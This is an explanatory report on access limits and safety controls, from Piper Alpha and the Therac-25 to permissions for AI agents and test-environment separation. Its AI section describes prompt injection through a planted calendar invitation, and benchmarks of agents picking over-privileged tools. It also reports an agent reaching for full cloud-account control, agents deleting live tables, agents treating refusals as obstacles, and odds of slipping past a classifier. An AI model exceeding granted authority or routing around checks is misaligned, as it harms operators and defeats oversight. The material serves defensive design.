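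Pump B stopped at about 9:45 to 9:50 that night, and the night shift needed pump A to keep production going. A production supervisor collected the pump's permit and signed it off, and a maintenance supervisor also signed it. The permit had no reference to the one for the valve. Cullen concluded that the crew had most likely fitted the plate loosely, and that condensate escaped past it when the operators started the pump. Investigators had almost no physical evidence for this, so they had to rely on witnesses.

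The explosion and the fires that followed killed 165 of the 226 people on board and two rescuers. The energy secretary told the British Parliament that Cullen had traced the disaster to failures of communication and weak management control (Hansard, 1990). The inquiry found that staff had "knowingly and flagrantly disregarded" the permit procedure. They often left out signatures and gas test results, and supervisors dropped permits on the control room desk at the end of a shift instead of handing them over in person. Occidental had already pleaded guilty over a worker's death that a permit failure had helped to cause, but made no substantive improvement. Earlier in 1988, a senior maintenance technician had raised concerns about the permits in a meeting at corporate headquarters. But managers didn't review the system themselves, and assumed it was working well because the safety operator who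 monitored it reported no problems.

Under the permit system, the night shift could start the pump unless they found out about the valve. Under lockout, the valve crew would have put their own lock on the pump's power supply and kept the key, so the night shift would have had to find the crew before starting the pump. A lock for the pump repair alone would not have helped, because the supervisors who signed off that permit would have had it removed. Cullen recommended that permit systems include locking and tagging isolation valves, and that equipment stay isolated until the work is complete enough to return it to service.

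Piper Alpha also shows how an access limit can interfere with other protection. Divers were working near the platform, so staff had switched the fire pumps to manual control to keep them from starting unexpectedly. A fire protection audit had recommended ending this practice five years earlier. After the explosion, nobody could reach the pumps to start them. Meanwhile, managers on the connected platforms waited for an instruction to shut down, and their pipelines kept feeding the fire for 30 to 60 minutes. Restricting who may start dangerous equipment makes sense, but many people should be allowed to stop it.

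### Interlocks and the Therac-25

An interlock makes a dangerous act physically impossible unless some condition holds. A press with an interlocked guard cannot close while the guard is open. In a trapped-key system, the same key opens a machine's cage and keeps its power switch on, so a worker has to cut the power to remove the key and open the cage. This gives much the same protection as lockout without relying on the worker to remember to apply a lock.

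The Therac-25, a radiation therapy machine made by Atomic Energy of Canada Limited (AECL), shows what can happen when a manufacturer removes hardware safeguards. It treated tumours with either electrons or X-rays. To make X-rays, it fired an electron beam about 100 times stronger than usual at a metal target, which a turntable moved into place. If the strong beam came on without the target, the patient would receive a massive overdose. The older Therac-20 had independent protective circuits and mechanical interlocks to prevent this, but AECL left many of them out of the Therac-25 and relied on software.

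Leveson and Clark Turner investigated the accidents in *An Investigation of the Therac-25 Accidents* (1993). Between June 1985 and January 1987, the Therac-25 massively overdosed six patients, and at least three died of their injuries. In one case in Tyler, Texas, the operator typed "x" for X-rays when she meant "e" for electrons, then corrected it within a few seconds. The software did not register the correction because it was still setting the magnets. The machine fired the strong beam with no target in its path, stopped, and displayed only "Malfunction 54". The operator was used to such messages and pressed the key to proceed, which gave the patient a second dose.

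The older Therac-20 turned out to have the same software fault as the Therac-25, but it still had hardware to stop the beam. At a teaching centre in Chicago, a physicist noticed that the Therac-20's fuses blew and its breakers tripped more often when new students arrived and entered data in unusual ways. He traced some of these shutdowns to the fault that had killed patients in Texas. Accident researchers can rarely compare the same fault so directly with and without a hardware safeguard.

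AECL's 1983 safety analysis left out software errors. It put the chance that the computer would select the wrong mode at four in a billion, and Leveson and Turner found no justification for that figure. After the accidents, the company added a separate check on the turntable's position and a hardware circuit that shuts off the beam independently of the software.

### Two people

Some dangerous actions have to remain possible, so the two-person rule forbids anyone to do them alone. The American military applies the rule to nuclear weapons. Each person must be authorised for the task and able to recognise a mistake or an unauthorised act by the other. In a Minuteman missile launch centre, the equipment enforces part of the rule, because two officers must turn their keys together and the switches are too far apart for one person to reach both.

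A two-person rule works well against a lone saboteur and against a slip that a colleague would notice. It protects less when both people believe the same wrong thing, or when one defers to the other. In *The Problem of Redundancy Problem* (2004), the political scientist Scott Sagan argues that adding people can make each of them less careful, because each expects the others to catch any error. In August 2007, airmen at Minot Air Force Base in North Dakota loaded six cruise missiles onto a bomber, believing they carried no nuclear warheads. Crews had skipped or cut short the required checks at several points, and the bomber flew the six nuclear weapons to Louisiana before anyone noticed they were missing.

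Hospitals use a similar rule when one nurse checks another's preparation of a drug. In *Effectiveness of double checking to reduce medication administration errors*, Koyama and colleagues (2020) reviewed the research and found too little evidence that two checks produce fewer errors than one. A second nurse who hears the expected answer before looking at the label adds very little. The rule requires the two nurses to judge separately, and a second signature doesn't prove that they did.

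### Nuclear weapons

Designers of nuclear weapons have to prevent accidental detonation even if the weapon burns, falls from an aircraft or is struck by lightning. In 1961 a bomber broke up over Goldsboro, North Carolina, and one of its two hydrogen bombs went through most of its arming steps as it fell. Parker Jones, a safety supervisor at the Sandia weapons laboratory, concluded in a 1969 memo that one simple low-voltage switch had prevented a catastrophe.

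In 1968 the Pentagon required the chance of an accidental nuclear explosion to be below one in a billion over a weapon's lifetime in normal conditions, and below one in a million in an accident such as a crash or fire. Nobody can confirm such figures by counting failures, so Sandia's engineers looked for designs whose safety would follow from simple physical facts. *The History of Nuclear Weapon Safety Devices* (Plummer and Greenwood, 1998) describes the resulting devices, which rest on three published principles.

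Isolation means surrounding the parts needed for a detonation with a barrier that keeps out electrical energy, including lightning and current from damaged wiring. The weapon still has to work when the president orders its use, so the barrier needs an opening. Incompatibility means that this opening responds only to a signal that an accident is unlikely to produce, such as a long and specific pattern of pulses. A stray voltage could close an ordinary switch but wouldn't produce that pattern.

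Inoperability deals with accidents severe enough to destroy the barrier. The designers choose a part that the weapon cannot detonate without and make it fail permanently at a lower temperature than the barrier does, so that a fire should disable the weapon before the barrier fails. They have to place the part and the barrier so that both heat up together, since a fire that reached the barrier first could destroy it while the weapon still worked.

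Each principle lets engineers rely on a claim about materials or signals that they can test in a laboratory, instead of a guess about the accident. These claims still depend on the parts being made correctly and on the designers having anticipated the conditions of a real accident.

### Rules, procedures and physical prevention

These controls differ in what they ask of people at the moment of danger.

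| Control | What it needs | How it fails |
|---|---|---|
| Rule or warning tag | Everyone sees it, understands it and obeys | Someone misses it or decides that it doesn't apply |
| Permit or second person | The right information reaches whoever is about to act, and people make the checks | Papers get separated, signatures become routine, one person trusts the other |
| Personal lock | The worker finds every energy source and locks each one | Nobody fits a lock, or a source goes unnoticed |
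| Interlock or other physical barrier | Designers foresee the dangerous act, and someone maintains the device | It wears out, someone bypasses or removes it, or the harm takes another route |

A lock, once in place, is much harder to defeat by accident than a rule or a permit, which can fail simply because someone forgets. OSHA requires locks that can be removed only with excessive force or unusual methods such as bolt cutters, so a person who defeats one generally does so deliberately. This is a strong reason to prefer physical prevention where the harm is severe and the dangerous act is easy to define. Physical prevention is less useful where the same act is safe on one day and deadly on another, as starting pump A was, because someone has to judge whether the act is safe and the lock can only enforce that judgement.

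People also defeat physical devices on purpose when these slow them down. In 2006 the HVBG, the federation of Germany's industrial accident insurers, estimated from a survey that workers bypassed about 37% of the protective devices on metalworking machines, permanently or from time to time. They often do this because the machine is hard to set up or clear with its guards closed. Locks can also get in the way, because a mechanic sometimes needs power to test or position a part. OSHA's rule lets her take her locks off for this once she has cleared away the tools and moved everyone out of the area, but she must cut the power and lock the machine again before she continues the repair.

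## Access limits for AI agents

The basic rule for giving permissions to software, least privilege, is much older than AI agents. Under this rule, every program and user should have only the rights that the job needs. Saltzer and Schroeder included it among their principles for designing secure computers in *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems* (1975). A program that can read a file but not change it can't destroy the file, even if the program is faulty or an attacker has taken it over.

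### The confused deputy

Least privilege is harder to apply when a program acts for more than one person. *The Confused Deputy* (Hardy, 1988) tells a nearly true story from Tymshare, a company that rented out time on its computers. Tymshare had a compiler, a program that turns written code into a form the computer can run. The compiler kept statistics in its own directory, so the company gave it permission to write there. The customers' billing records were in the same directory.

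Users could name a file to receive the compiler's debugging notes, and one of them named the billing file. The operating system checked whether the compiler was allowed to write there. It was, and the billing information was lost. The user had no right to write to that file, but the compiler did, and it had no way to specify whose authority it was using. Hardy therefore called it a confused deputy.

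Extra checks didn't solve the problem. When Hardy last wrote down Tymshare's conditions for opening a file, they contained fourteen "ands" and "ors". He preferred capabilities, which Saltzer and Schroeder define as unforgeable tickets that prove the holder's right to use an object. A user who wanted debugging notes would give the compiler a ticket for one of her own files, and she couldn't get it to open the billing file just by supplying that file's name.

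AI agents are in the same position as the compiler because they hold a company's credentials while reading emails and web pages written by strangers. If an agent follows an instruction that a stranger planted in that text, it uses the company's authority for the stranger's purpose. Security researchers call this prompt injection. In *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents*, Surapani, Kakitapelli and colleagues (2026) treat it as a form of the confused deputy problem and argue that the severity of an attack depends on how much authority the agent holds at that moment, not on how clever the planted text is.

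### One refund, from request to payment

Suppose an online shop uses an agent to handle complaints, and a customer writes that her €38 kettle arrived broken. The shop can limit the agent at five points between her message and the payment.

The shop's engineers begin by choosing which tools the model can see. The agent has to look up orders, write replies and issue refunds. It never has to change prices or delete accounts, so the engineers leave those tools off its list. *Capability Minimization as a Safety Primitive* (2026) treats the visible tools as the agent's standing authority. Models sometimes call tools they weren't offered, so the server also has to refuse those calls.

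The next limit restricts when the agent can use a tool. The refund tool is on the list, but the server accepts a refund only after the agent has looked up the order and the customer has confirmed what she wants.

The server can also check the arguments, which are the details the agent fills in when it calls a tool. For a refund, it can require that the order belongs to the logged-in customer, that the amount is no more than she paid, and that the money goes back to the card she used. Agents do get these things wrong. *LEANGUARD* (2026) describes a checker that examines an agent's tool calls before they run. On a customer-service benchmark, it caught 572 calls the agent had no authority to make. In 338 of them the agent was about to change something without the customer's confirmation, in 268 it was acting on something the customer didn't own, and some calls had both problems.

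The shop could also use Hardy's idea. When the lookup succeeds, the server could give the agent a ticket for one refund on that order, up to €38, valid for ten minutes. A planted message would then be unable to make the agent refund somebody else's order.

A fourth limit applies to the data a lookup returns. The agent needs the item, the price and the delivery date to decide on a refund. If the lookup leaves out the customer's address and card number, the agent can't reveal them.

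Finally, the agent may pass part of the work to a sub-agent, for example to examine a photograph of the kettle. The sub-agent needs access to the photograph but not permission to make payments. Surapani and colleagues found that Amazon's Bedrock Agents platform doesn't narrow permissions in this way, because a collaborating agent has whatever permissions the company granted to the role. *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes another problem in Anthropic's coding agent, Claude Code. Inside the sub-agent, the first agent's instruction takes the place of the user's message, so any task looks as if the user had authorised it. Claude Code therefore checks the task before the sub-agent receives it, and reviews the sub-agent's actions before the results return to the first agent.

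### Bounding the loss

These limits can't show whether the kettle was really broken. A customer who lies gets €38, and if others learn that the agent accepts every claim, many more will try. The shop therefore needs a limit on total refunds as well as on each one.

Say the agent may issue 20 refunds an hour of at most €50 each. If it starts to pay every claim and nobody notices for four hours, the most the shop can lose is:

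20 refunds an hour × €50 × 4 hours = €4,000

The calculation doesn't require knowing what might go wrong with the agent, or how often, so it is useful for a new technology with no failure statistics. It does depend on how soon somebody notices the problem. If the trouble starts at six on Friday evening and the staff return at eight on Monday morning, 62 hours pass and the possible loss is €62,000. An additional limit of €2,000 per calendar day would reduce that to €8,000.

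The refund counter belongs in the payment service, where the agent can't reset it, and it has to cover every copy of the agent. Ten copies with separate counters could lose €40,000 in four hours. If the counter resets on the hour, the agent can issue 20 refunds just before a reset and 20 just after, so a four-hour stretch can contain five hourly allowances, or €5,000. Counting refunds over the previous 60 minutes prevents this.

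Information is harder to count than money. For example, an assistant allowed to read a person's calendar, location and contacts can work out relationships that none of the three reveals alone. Surapani and colleagues reviewed 89 sources and found no mechanism that limits the total amount an agent may learn for a given task.

Permissions can also combine across agents. Parisel (2026), in *A Theory of Least Autonomy in AI*, points out that an agent with no access to sensitive data may still be able to approve someone else's access. One agent may also write a file that another reads and acts on. A list of each agent's own permissions would miss both cases. Parisel proposes mapping which agents can influence which, then reviewing the combined reach of each connected group. The proposal is a mathematical framework with a worked example, so its value in a real company is not yet known.

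### Why an instruction is not a limit

Surapani and colleagues argue that neither a prompt nor training for good behaviour can enforce a limit, because nobody can verify that a model will obey it for every possible input. If the shop wrote all its rules into the agent's prompt instead, this would be easy to do, and the agent would probably follow them most of the time. Training also rewards a measurable stand-in for what people want, so a model may learn to pursue something its user did not authorise. They still consider training useful as a first filter, because a model that proposes fewer forbidden actions leaves fewer for the outer checks to catch.

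In one example of access limits, a user asks a calendar assistant to summarise the week's meetings, and the system gives it permission to read only that week's calendar. One invitation contains a planted instruction to send the user's salary information to an outside address. The assistant follows it and tries to look up the salary, but a program outside the model blocks the lookup because the permission covers only the calendar. The program also blocks the assistant's next attempt, which is to send an email, and records both refusals so that the user can review them.

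The program only compared each call with the grant, so it didn't have to recognise the sentence as an attack. A filter that looks for suspicious wording would have to recognise every new way of disguising an attack.

A check's location also affects what information it has and which actions it covers. A check close to the model has access to the user's request and the earlier steps, but an agent or sub-agent may reach the tool by a route that avoids it. A check in the email service catches messages sent by any route, but it receives only a valid credential and an outside address. Without more information, it must either block all outside mail or let this message through. Surapani and colleagues therefore recommend checks in several places. A sandbox, for instance, can stop a command that deletes a whole disk, but it can't determine whether the user wanted an email sent.

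### Agents that take more power than they need

Outer checks leave the agent free to choose among the tools it may use, and it can choose one that is more powerful than necessary. *When Lower Privileges Suffice* (Yang, Bu and colleagues, 2026) tests this choice with ToolPrivBench, a set of 544 scenarios in eight fields, from databases to healthcare. Each scenario gives the agent a task and six tools, any of which can complete the task alone. Three of the tools are ordinary, and the other three have more power than the task needs.

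In one scenario, the agent has to record that an employee has a new manager. An ordinary tool makes the change through the personnel system, with its usual checks and notifications, while a more powerful tool skips them by writing directly to the database.

The simulated ordinary tools may also return temporary errors unrelated to permissions, such as a lost connection. The agent has five turns to retry, use another ordinary tool, switch to a powerful one or stop. Yang and colleagues counted how often the agent used a powerful tool while an ordinary one remained untried.

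Six of the eleven models chose a powerful tool in more than 30% of scenarios. The rate was below 10% for Claude Sonnet 4.6, GPT-5.2 and GLM-5, and reached 64.9% for Qwen3-8B, a small model that anyone can download. Models chose powerful tools more often after ordinary tools failed. GPT-5.2 chose one immediately in only five scenarios, but did so after trying one ordinary tool in 13 and after trying two in 35.

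General safety training didn't reliably help. When Yang and colleagues trained two small models to refuse harmful requests, both became much safer on a standard test of harmful behaviour. But on ToolPrivBench, one improved slightly, from 68.8% to 62.5%, and the other got worse, from 50.4% to 60.7%. Training aimed at this habit worked better, reducing Qwen3-8B's rate to 27% of scenarios.

In *Does Showing Agents the Privilege of Their Tools Reduce Over-Privileged Tool Selection?* (October 2026), Parkinson, Vallati and colleagues tested a simpler approach. They ran the same scenarios on eight models. In some runs they added a label to each tool, such as "administer, cost 9/10". In others they instructed the agent to prefer the least powerful tool and to retry after an error, or combined this instruction with the labels. Every ordinary tool failed on its first call and worked on its second,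 so no agent needed a powerful one. The table shows six of the models.

| Model | Powerful tool too early: no help | Labels | Instruction | Both | Finished without a powerful tool: no help | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-30B | 63.4% | 48.0% | 21.3% | 6.8% | 11.8% | 31.2% |
| Qwen3.5-397B | 38.4% | 19.1% | 9.9% | 2.9% | 18.8% | 51.1% |
| DeepSeek-v3.2 | 18.6% | 5.7% | 5.0% | 0.9% | 3.9% | 30.7% |
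| Kimi K2.5 | 18.0% | 5.5% | 3.9% | 1.7% | 5.5% | 30.7% |
| GPT-5.2 | 5.7% | 2.4% | 1.5% | 0.0% | 50.9% | 65.8% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 1.5% | 1.1% | 0.7% | 0.9% | 11.9% | 20.0% |

The "too early" columns make the labels look better than they are, because the benchmark doesn't count it as an error when a model tries all three ordinary tools once and then uses a powerful one. With labels alone, most models did this. Even with both kinds of help, Kimi K2.5 eventually used a powerful tool in 57% of scenarios. The content of the labels did matter, since notes in the same format about each tool's response time didn't improve any model's results. Claude Sonnet 4.6 usually tried each ordinary tool once, then stopped and reported the errors, so it completed only about a fifth of the tasks.

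Both studies are simulations, and newer models have since replaced the ones they tested, but the behavior still occurs. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that one of the company's agents, asked to set up read-only access to billing, tried to use a role with full control of the company's cloud account, but a separate check stopped it.

Labels and instructions take very little effort, so developers may as well use them. But if an ordinary tool can do the job, withholding a more powerful one is the surest way to keep an agent from using it.

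### What human approval catches

Many agents ask a person for approval before running a command or changing a file. In theory this resembles the two-person rule for dangerous actions, but people approve nearly every request. Anthropic reports that Claude Code's users accept 97% of them. Most commands are harmless, so a high approval rate alone is weak evidence that people approve without checking.

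An outside company ran an experiment for Anthropic to test whether people notice a dangerous command when one appears. The 1,053 paid testers worked on a coding task with an agent. At one point in each session, the text of an approval request changed to show a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers, or 13.6%, refused it. About 17% refused when it appeared early in a session, but only about 5% refused after 50 or more requests. An automated classifier, a model that judges each command, blocked 89% of the same commands.

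Human approval in this experiment had a probability of failure on demand (PFD) of 0.86. An engineer might credit an operator who responds to an alarm with a tenfold risk reduction, or a PFD of 0.1. Keeping the human as a second layer behind the classifier would have helped very little. The testers caught six of the 116 commands that the classifier missed, so together the two would have stopped 89.6%.

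Developers at work may do better than the testers, who weren't using their own code and had nothing to lose. Anthropic also had an interest in the comparison, since it published the results to explain why it was making the classifier the default. But other evidence also suggests that approval requests become less effective. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports of agents damaging files and found that problems with user review contributed to 105 of them. In 80, the user had let the agent proceed without asking for approval. In 31, the request didn't show what the command would do. For example, a request to run "setup.py" looks routine, but the script can contain anything.

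Something similar happens when people review agent-written code. In *Habituation at the Gate* (2026), reviewers' approval rate for GitHub's Copilot agent rose by 9.1 percentage points with repeated reviews. Among people who reviewed several agents, approval rose by similar amounts for Copilot, Codex and Devin. This pattern is better explained by a change in the reviewers than by an improvement in one agent, although all the agents may have improved over the period.

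*Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), a study of how software practitioners decide on permissions, suggests that rising approval may come from habit, fatigue or pressure to deliver, and not necessarily from greater trust. *From Delegation to Action Approval* (2026) cites usage data in which experienced Claude Code users switched on automatic approval more often but also interrupted the agent more often. These users may still be paying attention, but to the work as a whole instead of each command.

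### Asking less often

People seem to pay more attention to larger decisions. Claude Code's users reject 39% of the plans it presents, compared with 3% of individual requests. Some of those rejections are surely about style or approach rather than danger, but they show that people read the plans. *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026) describes several products built on this idea. Some ask the user to approve a whole plan. Others let the agent work freely in a sandbox and ask for approval only when it tries to reach something outside. Others let the user edit an action before approving it.

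Surapani and colleagues want each approval request to show the action, its target, the data involved and whatever led the agent to propose it. The user should be able to approve the action once, narrow it or refuse. They would reserve such requests for payments, deletions, messages to outsiders, changes to permissions and the release of new software. Even this may produce too many requests for the refund agent, since a person who approves 20 refunds an hour will soon stop reading the requests. The shop could let refunds of up to €50 go through under the hourly limit and ask a person about larger ones.

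A company can also make an action reversible, so that it needs no approval in advance. The company with the clinic bookings could have its delete command move records to a holding area for seven days. Emptying that area would require a credential the agent doesn't have. A mistaken deletion would still hide the bookings until someone noticed and staff restored them. Similarly, Claude Code lets the agent edit files inside a project without a check because developers can review those changes in the project's version history. Payments and emails are harder to reverse, but a company can hold them for an hour before sending them if the customer can wait.

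For the remaining actions, Anthropic replaces the human with its classifier. The classifier receives the user's messages and the agent's commands but not the agent's explanations, so those explanations can't lead it to approve an action. A quick first pass flags doubtful actions, and a slower second pass reviews them.

In Anthropic's earlier tests, the classifier missed 17% of 52 real cases in which an agent had gone beyond its instructions. With so few cases, the true rate could be from about 9% to 30%. In the cases it missed, the classifier usually detected the danger but wrongly classed the action as approved by the user. For instance, a request to "clean up" some proposed code doesn't authorise the agent to overwrite the project's history.

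After the classifier blocks three actions in a row, or 20 in a session, Claude Code stops and turns to a person. If each attempt had an independent 17% chance of getting through, an agent that kept trying would still have a 43% chance of succeeding before the third block. The real figure is probably lower, because the classifier is likely to classify similar commands the same way. Anthropic still recommends careful human review for high-stakes changes to live systems.

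### The cost of tight limits

A limit that stops harmful actions will also stop some useful ones. *Least-Privilege Auditing of Agent Tool Calls with Intent Graphs and Reasoning-Guided Escalation* (2026) measured this on AgentDojo, a benchmark in which planted instructions try to hijack an agent. The method lists the permitted tools based only on the user's request, before the agent reads anything written by others. This blocked about 93% of otherwise successful attacks, but at least 15% of harmless tasks needed a tool that wasn't on the list. A simpler filter supplied with the benchmark gave similar protection without making the agent less useful, so the trade-off isn't fixed. These results come from one benchmark and one agent model, so they may not hold elsewhere.

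Vetting tools in advance has the same difficulty. *ToolGuardian* (2026) describes a system that decides which tools an agent may have. With the most detailed information about each tool, its strict policy rejected seven of eight malicious tools, but it also rejected two of eight harmless ones and restricted the other six. Rejecting the two harmless tools was understandable, since harmless software can also run other programs or capture the screen.

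Anthropic's classifier wrongly blocks 0.4% of harmless actions, so an agent that submits 200 of them has a 55% chance of at least one false refusal. Long tasks would often fail if each refusal ended the session, so Claude Code tells the agent why the action was blocked and lets it look for a safer way. But *Let the Agent Do It?* points out that a user who refuses a request may object to the whole idea, while the agent treats the refusal as an obstacle to get around.

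People remove limits that slow them down, much as machine operators bypass safety guards. A quarter of interactive Claude Code sessions start with permission checks switched off. *The Vulnerability With No CVE* (Salomon, Shaked and Noga, 2026) describes three developers on one team who had switched off the checks because permission requests interrupted their work. Their agents could also reach credentials for live databases, and two of the agents deleted tables from live systems during ordinary debugging.

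Both tables were temporary, and the developers had just made them and meant to rebuild them, so the company lost nothing. But no control would have protected an important table from the same action. Salomon and colleagues, who work for a security company, recommend read-only access to live databases by default, temporary rights for specific jobs, and separate approval before any change to a table's structure. The developers could then work without interruption almost everywhere else.

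## Keeping development, testing and live operation apart

Developers and agents with read-only access to a live database still need somewhere to try out changes, so software companies run several copies of the same system. Programmers write code in a development environment and check it in a test environment. Many companies also rehearse each release in staging, a copy that resembles the live system as closely as is practical. A mistake in any of these copies should waste only time, but this is true only if the copy shares nothing important with the live system.

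### How a change goes live

The invented company that handles bookings for clinics would have to separate at least five things. Its test database should contain made-up patients, because copying real records into it would let everyone with test access read them. The test credentials should not work on the live database. The test network should have no route to the live one, so that a program with the wrong address in its settings fails harmlessly. The development and test systems need their own equipment, or a test that fills a disk could stop the clinics from taking bookings. Finally, whoever writes a change should not be able to put it into live use on their own.

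Suppose a programmer wants the system to text patients the day before an appointment. She writes the code in the development environment, and a colleague reviews it. Automatic tests then run it on made-up bookings, with a dummy phone service that stores the messages without sending them. In staging, the engineers rehearse the release, including any change to the database. Someone responsible for the live system approves the release, and a program copies the tested version, unchanged, to the live servers. If the programmer rebuilt the code by hand instead, the clinics might get a version that nobody had tested.

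Engineers often switch on a new version for a small share of users first. Suppose the clinics make 100,000 bookings a day and the new code corrupts one booking in 1,000. A full release would corrupt about 100 bookings a day, while a release to 1% of users would handle 1,000 bookings a day and corrupt about one. The chance of at least one corrupted booking in the smaller release is 1 − 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰, or 63%, on the first day and 95% within three days. So the company would probably learn of the fault after about three bookings had been corrupted, provided somebody is checking.

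Staged release can't reliably catch rare faults. By the same arithmetic, if the fault occurred once in a million bookings, the 1% trial would have to run for about 3,000 days to have a 95% chance of exposing it. Deliberate tests before the release therefore have to catch rare faults with severe results.

If the trial goes badly, the engineers roll back to the previous version. This is easy for code but harder for data, because the old version may be unable to read records that the new one saved in a different format. The engineers also can't recall text messages that patients have already received. To keep records readable after a rollback, engineers often change the database in small steps that both versions can handle, and remove the old format only after the new version has run for a while.

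Several standards require this kind of separation. ISO/IEC 27001, the international standard for managing information security, lists the separation of development, test and production environments among its controls, although a company can omit a control if it justifies doing so. SP 800-53, the control catalogue from the American standards institute NIST, requires operators of high-impact federal systems to analyse changes in a separate test environment before they go live. PCI DSS, the standard for companies that handle payment cards, requires access controls between the environments and prohibits real card numbers in test systems unless those systems have the same protection as the live one.

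### Test data in a missile warning system

On 9 November 1979, computers inside Cheyenne Mountain in Colorado reported a mass missile attack on North America to NORAD, the joint American and Canadian air defence command. According to the U.S. Space Force, NORAD had scheduled a test of new warning software that day, which would simulate a world war on an offline backup system. But *NORAD's Missile Warning System* (1981), a report by the GAO, which audits for the US Congress, explains that the simulated attack entered the live warning computers.

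The attack also appeared on screens at the Pentagon and at the headquarters of the bomber and missile forces. Ten fighters took off, as did the president's emergency command aircraft, though the president was not aboard. The National Security Archive's *The 3 A.M. Phone Call* (2012), a collection of declassified documents, quotes a memoir by Robert Gates, who later became defense secretary. According to Gates, an aide woke Zbigniew Brzezinski, the national security adviser, to report 250 Soviet missiles, then called back to say there were 2,200. Brzezinski was a minute away from telephoning President Carter when the aide called again to say that the other warning systems had detected no launches. Those systems were an independent layer because the simulated data had not reached them.

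The investigators never confirmed newspaper reports that someone had loaded the wrong tape. Hartinger (1980), NORAD's commander, told the head of the Air Force that four months of work had failed to reproduce the exact fault, and that a person, a computer or both could have caused it. NORAD therefore couldn't repair the specific defect. Instead, it stopped testing on the live computers and built a separate test centre in Colorado Springs for $16 million, with equipment equivalent to the system in the mountain, because this would work whatever the cause had been.

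Seven months later, another way of mixing testing with live operation caused two more false alarms. NORAD used to check its lines to other command posts by sending them ordinary missile warning messages in which the number of missiles was zero. Because these tests had the same format as real warnings, one wrong digit could turn them into a false alarm. On 3 June 1980, a faulty 46-cent chip began to replace the zeros with other digits, and the command posts received what looked like a mass attack. Bomber crews started their engines. On 6 June, while NORAD was running its computers to find the fault, it happened again. The remedies GAO lists include replacing the line checks with standard communications test messages.

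People disagreed about how dangerous these events were. Defense Secretary Harold Brown assured Carter that the people reading the data would prevent any irreversible step. Sagan, a political scientist who doubts that adding people always makes a system safer, thinks the outcome could have been worse if a false alarm had coincided with Soviet missile tests or a political crisis. GAO later told Congress that American forces had come "uncomfortably close to premature reactions".

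### Test wiring at Waterloo station

In August 2017, engineers were lengthening platforms at London Waterloo while trains kept running from the rest of the station. The work required changes to the interlocking, a system of electrical relays that lets a signal turn green only when the points ahead (the movable rails that send a train one way or another) are locked in the right position. *Collision at London Waterloo* (2018), by Britain's Rail Accident Investigation Branch, explains how test equipment came to affect the live railway.

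Testers used a test desk, a panel of switches that imitated the electrical signals from the points, to test the interlocking without moving any rails. The desk's 664 wires stayed attached to the interlocking even when trains were running. The testers isolated the desk by removing links between those wires and the switches. This worked as long as the desk matched the interlocking.

The designers finished the desk in June 2016. A year later, other engineers changed the circuits for points number 1524, which had three pairs of movable ends. All three pairs had shared a circuit for reporting their position, but the change gave the third pair, C, a separate one. Nobody updated the desk, so it could not imitate pair C during a test on 13 August. A tester devised a fix that used four extra wires to join the two circuits. This got the desk working again, but the wires were still in place when trains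 returned the next morning.

The extra wires had no effect as long as the points didn't move. But early on 15 August another group of testers, who didn't know about the wires, called the points to the other position and back. Pairs A and B moved, but pair C didn't because workers had fixed it in place. As A and B were moving back, current from pair C's detector reached their relay through the extra wires. The interlocking therefore registered A and B as already in place and cut the power to the motor, leaving both pairs halfway between positions.

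At 5.40 a passenger train got a green signal. The driver noticed that the rails ahead were wrong, which drivers aren't expected to check, and braked, but the train still hit a stationary engineering train at 13 miles an hour. The collision caused no reported injuries. The engineering train was there as a barrier between the open tracks and the building site.

Several rules should have prevented this. Network Rail, which owns the track, requires different people to design, install and test signalling. A tester may ask an installer to make the wiring match the approved drawings, but may not design new wiring, and a different tester has to verify the work. The fix bypassed all of these rules. The test plan also required all three pairs of points to be clipped and padlocked and their motors disconnected, which would have kept the points still regardless of the wiring. Pairs A and B were free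 to move, although the testers believed these measures were in place.

Staff had also had earlier chances to notice that the desk was out of date. The interlocking's drawings didn't show the desk's wires. RAIB thinks that if they had, the designers who altered the circuits would probably have realised that the desk needed changing too. Just before the August works, managers at the testing company learned that the desk no longer matched the interlocking, but they expected only minor problems and didn't tell all the testers. The desk had simulated the points correctly when it was new, but a later change on the live side made it unsafe to use without improvisation.

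The railway had learned this lesson before, after a much worse accident. In comments on RAIB's *Report 19/2018* (2018), the chief inspector, Simon French, recalled the 1988 collision at Clapham Junction, which killed 35 people and injured 484. The immediate cause was a signalling technician's poor working practice, and the public inquiry led to much stricter control of signalling work. RAIB was concerned that the industry was forgetting why those controls existed. It made three recommendations on the knowledge, attitudes and working habits of signalling staff. Stewart (2022), writing for the rail regulator in *RAIB Report*, recorded all three as "Implemented".

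### Old code at Knight Capital

Knight Capital was an American broker that accounted for about a tenth of all trading in listed US shares. On 1 August 2012 it lost more than $460 million after an incomplete software release. The market regulator's *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (SEC, 2013) describes the release.

Knight had written new code for its router, the program that splits customers' orders into smaller ones and sends them to exchanges. The code was for a New York Stock Exchange programme that would start on 1 August. The new code was meant to replace an old function called Power Peg, which Knight had stopped using in 2003 but never deleted. The programmers reused the flag (a setting attached to each order) that had once activated Power Peg. Power Peg had also become dangerous, because in 2005 Knight had moved the counter that stopped it once an order was complete,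 without retesting Power Peg afterwards.

From 27 July, Knight installed the new code on a few servers at a time. A technician missed one of the eight servers. Knight had no written procedure requiring a second person to check, and nobody did. The gradual installation couldn't reveal the mistake because the orders the code was written for started only on 1 August, when all the servers began processing them at once.

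Seven servers handled these orders correctly. On the eighth, the flag activated Power Peg, which kept sending orders without registering that it had already filled the customer orders. Over 45 minutes, 212 customer orders produced 4 million trades, about 19,000 per order. The eventual loss averaged roughly $10 million per minute.

The engineers tried a rollback by removing the new code from the seven servers where it was working, but incoming orders still carried the reused flag, so Power Peg started on those servers too. A rollback is safe only if the old version can handle the inputs the system is now receiving, and Knight had no procedure for checking this under pressure.

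Knight's computers sent staff 97 emails containing the words "Power Peg disabled" before the market opened, but Knight hadn't designed these messages as alerts, and nobody acted on them. The account in which the unwanted shares piled up had a $2 million limit, but the limit wasn't connected to the router, so nothing stopped the router from sending orders when the account exceeded it. Knight later agreed to pay a $12 million penalty in what SEC (2013) described as its first case under the rule requiring brokers to control the risks of their market access.

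A simple automatic check would have caught the missed server by computing a short fingerprint of the code on each machine and keeping the new feature off until all eight matched. Giving the new feature its own flag would have made the mistake nearly harmless, because that flag would not have started Power Peg on a server with the old code.

### Zones and one-way links in industrial plants

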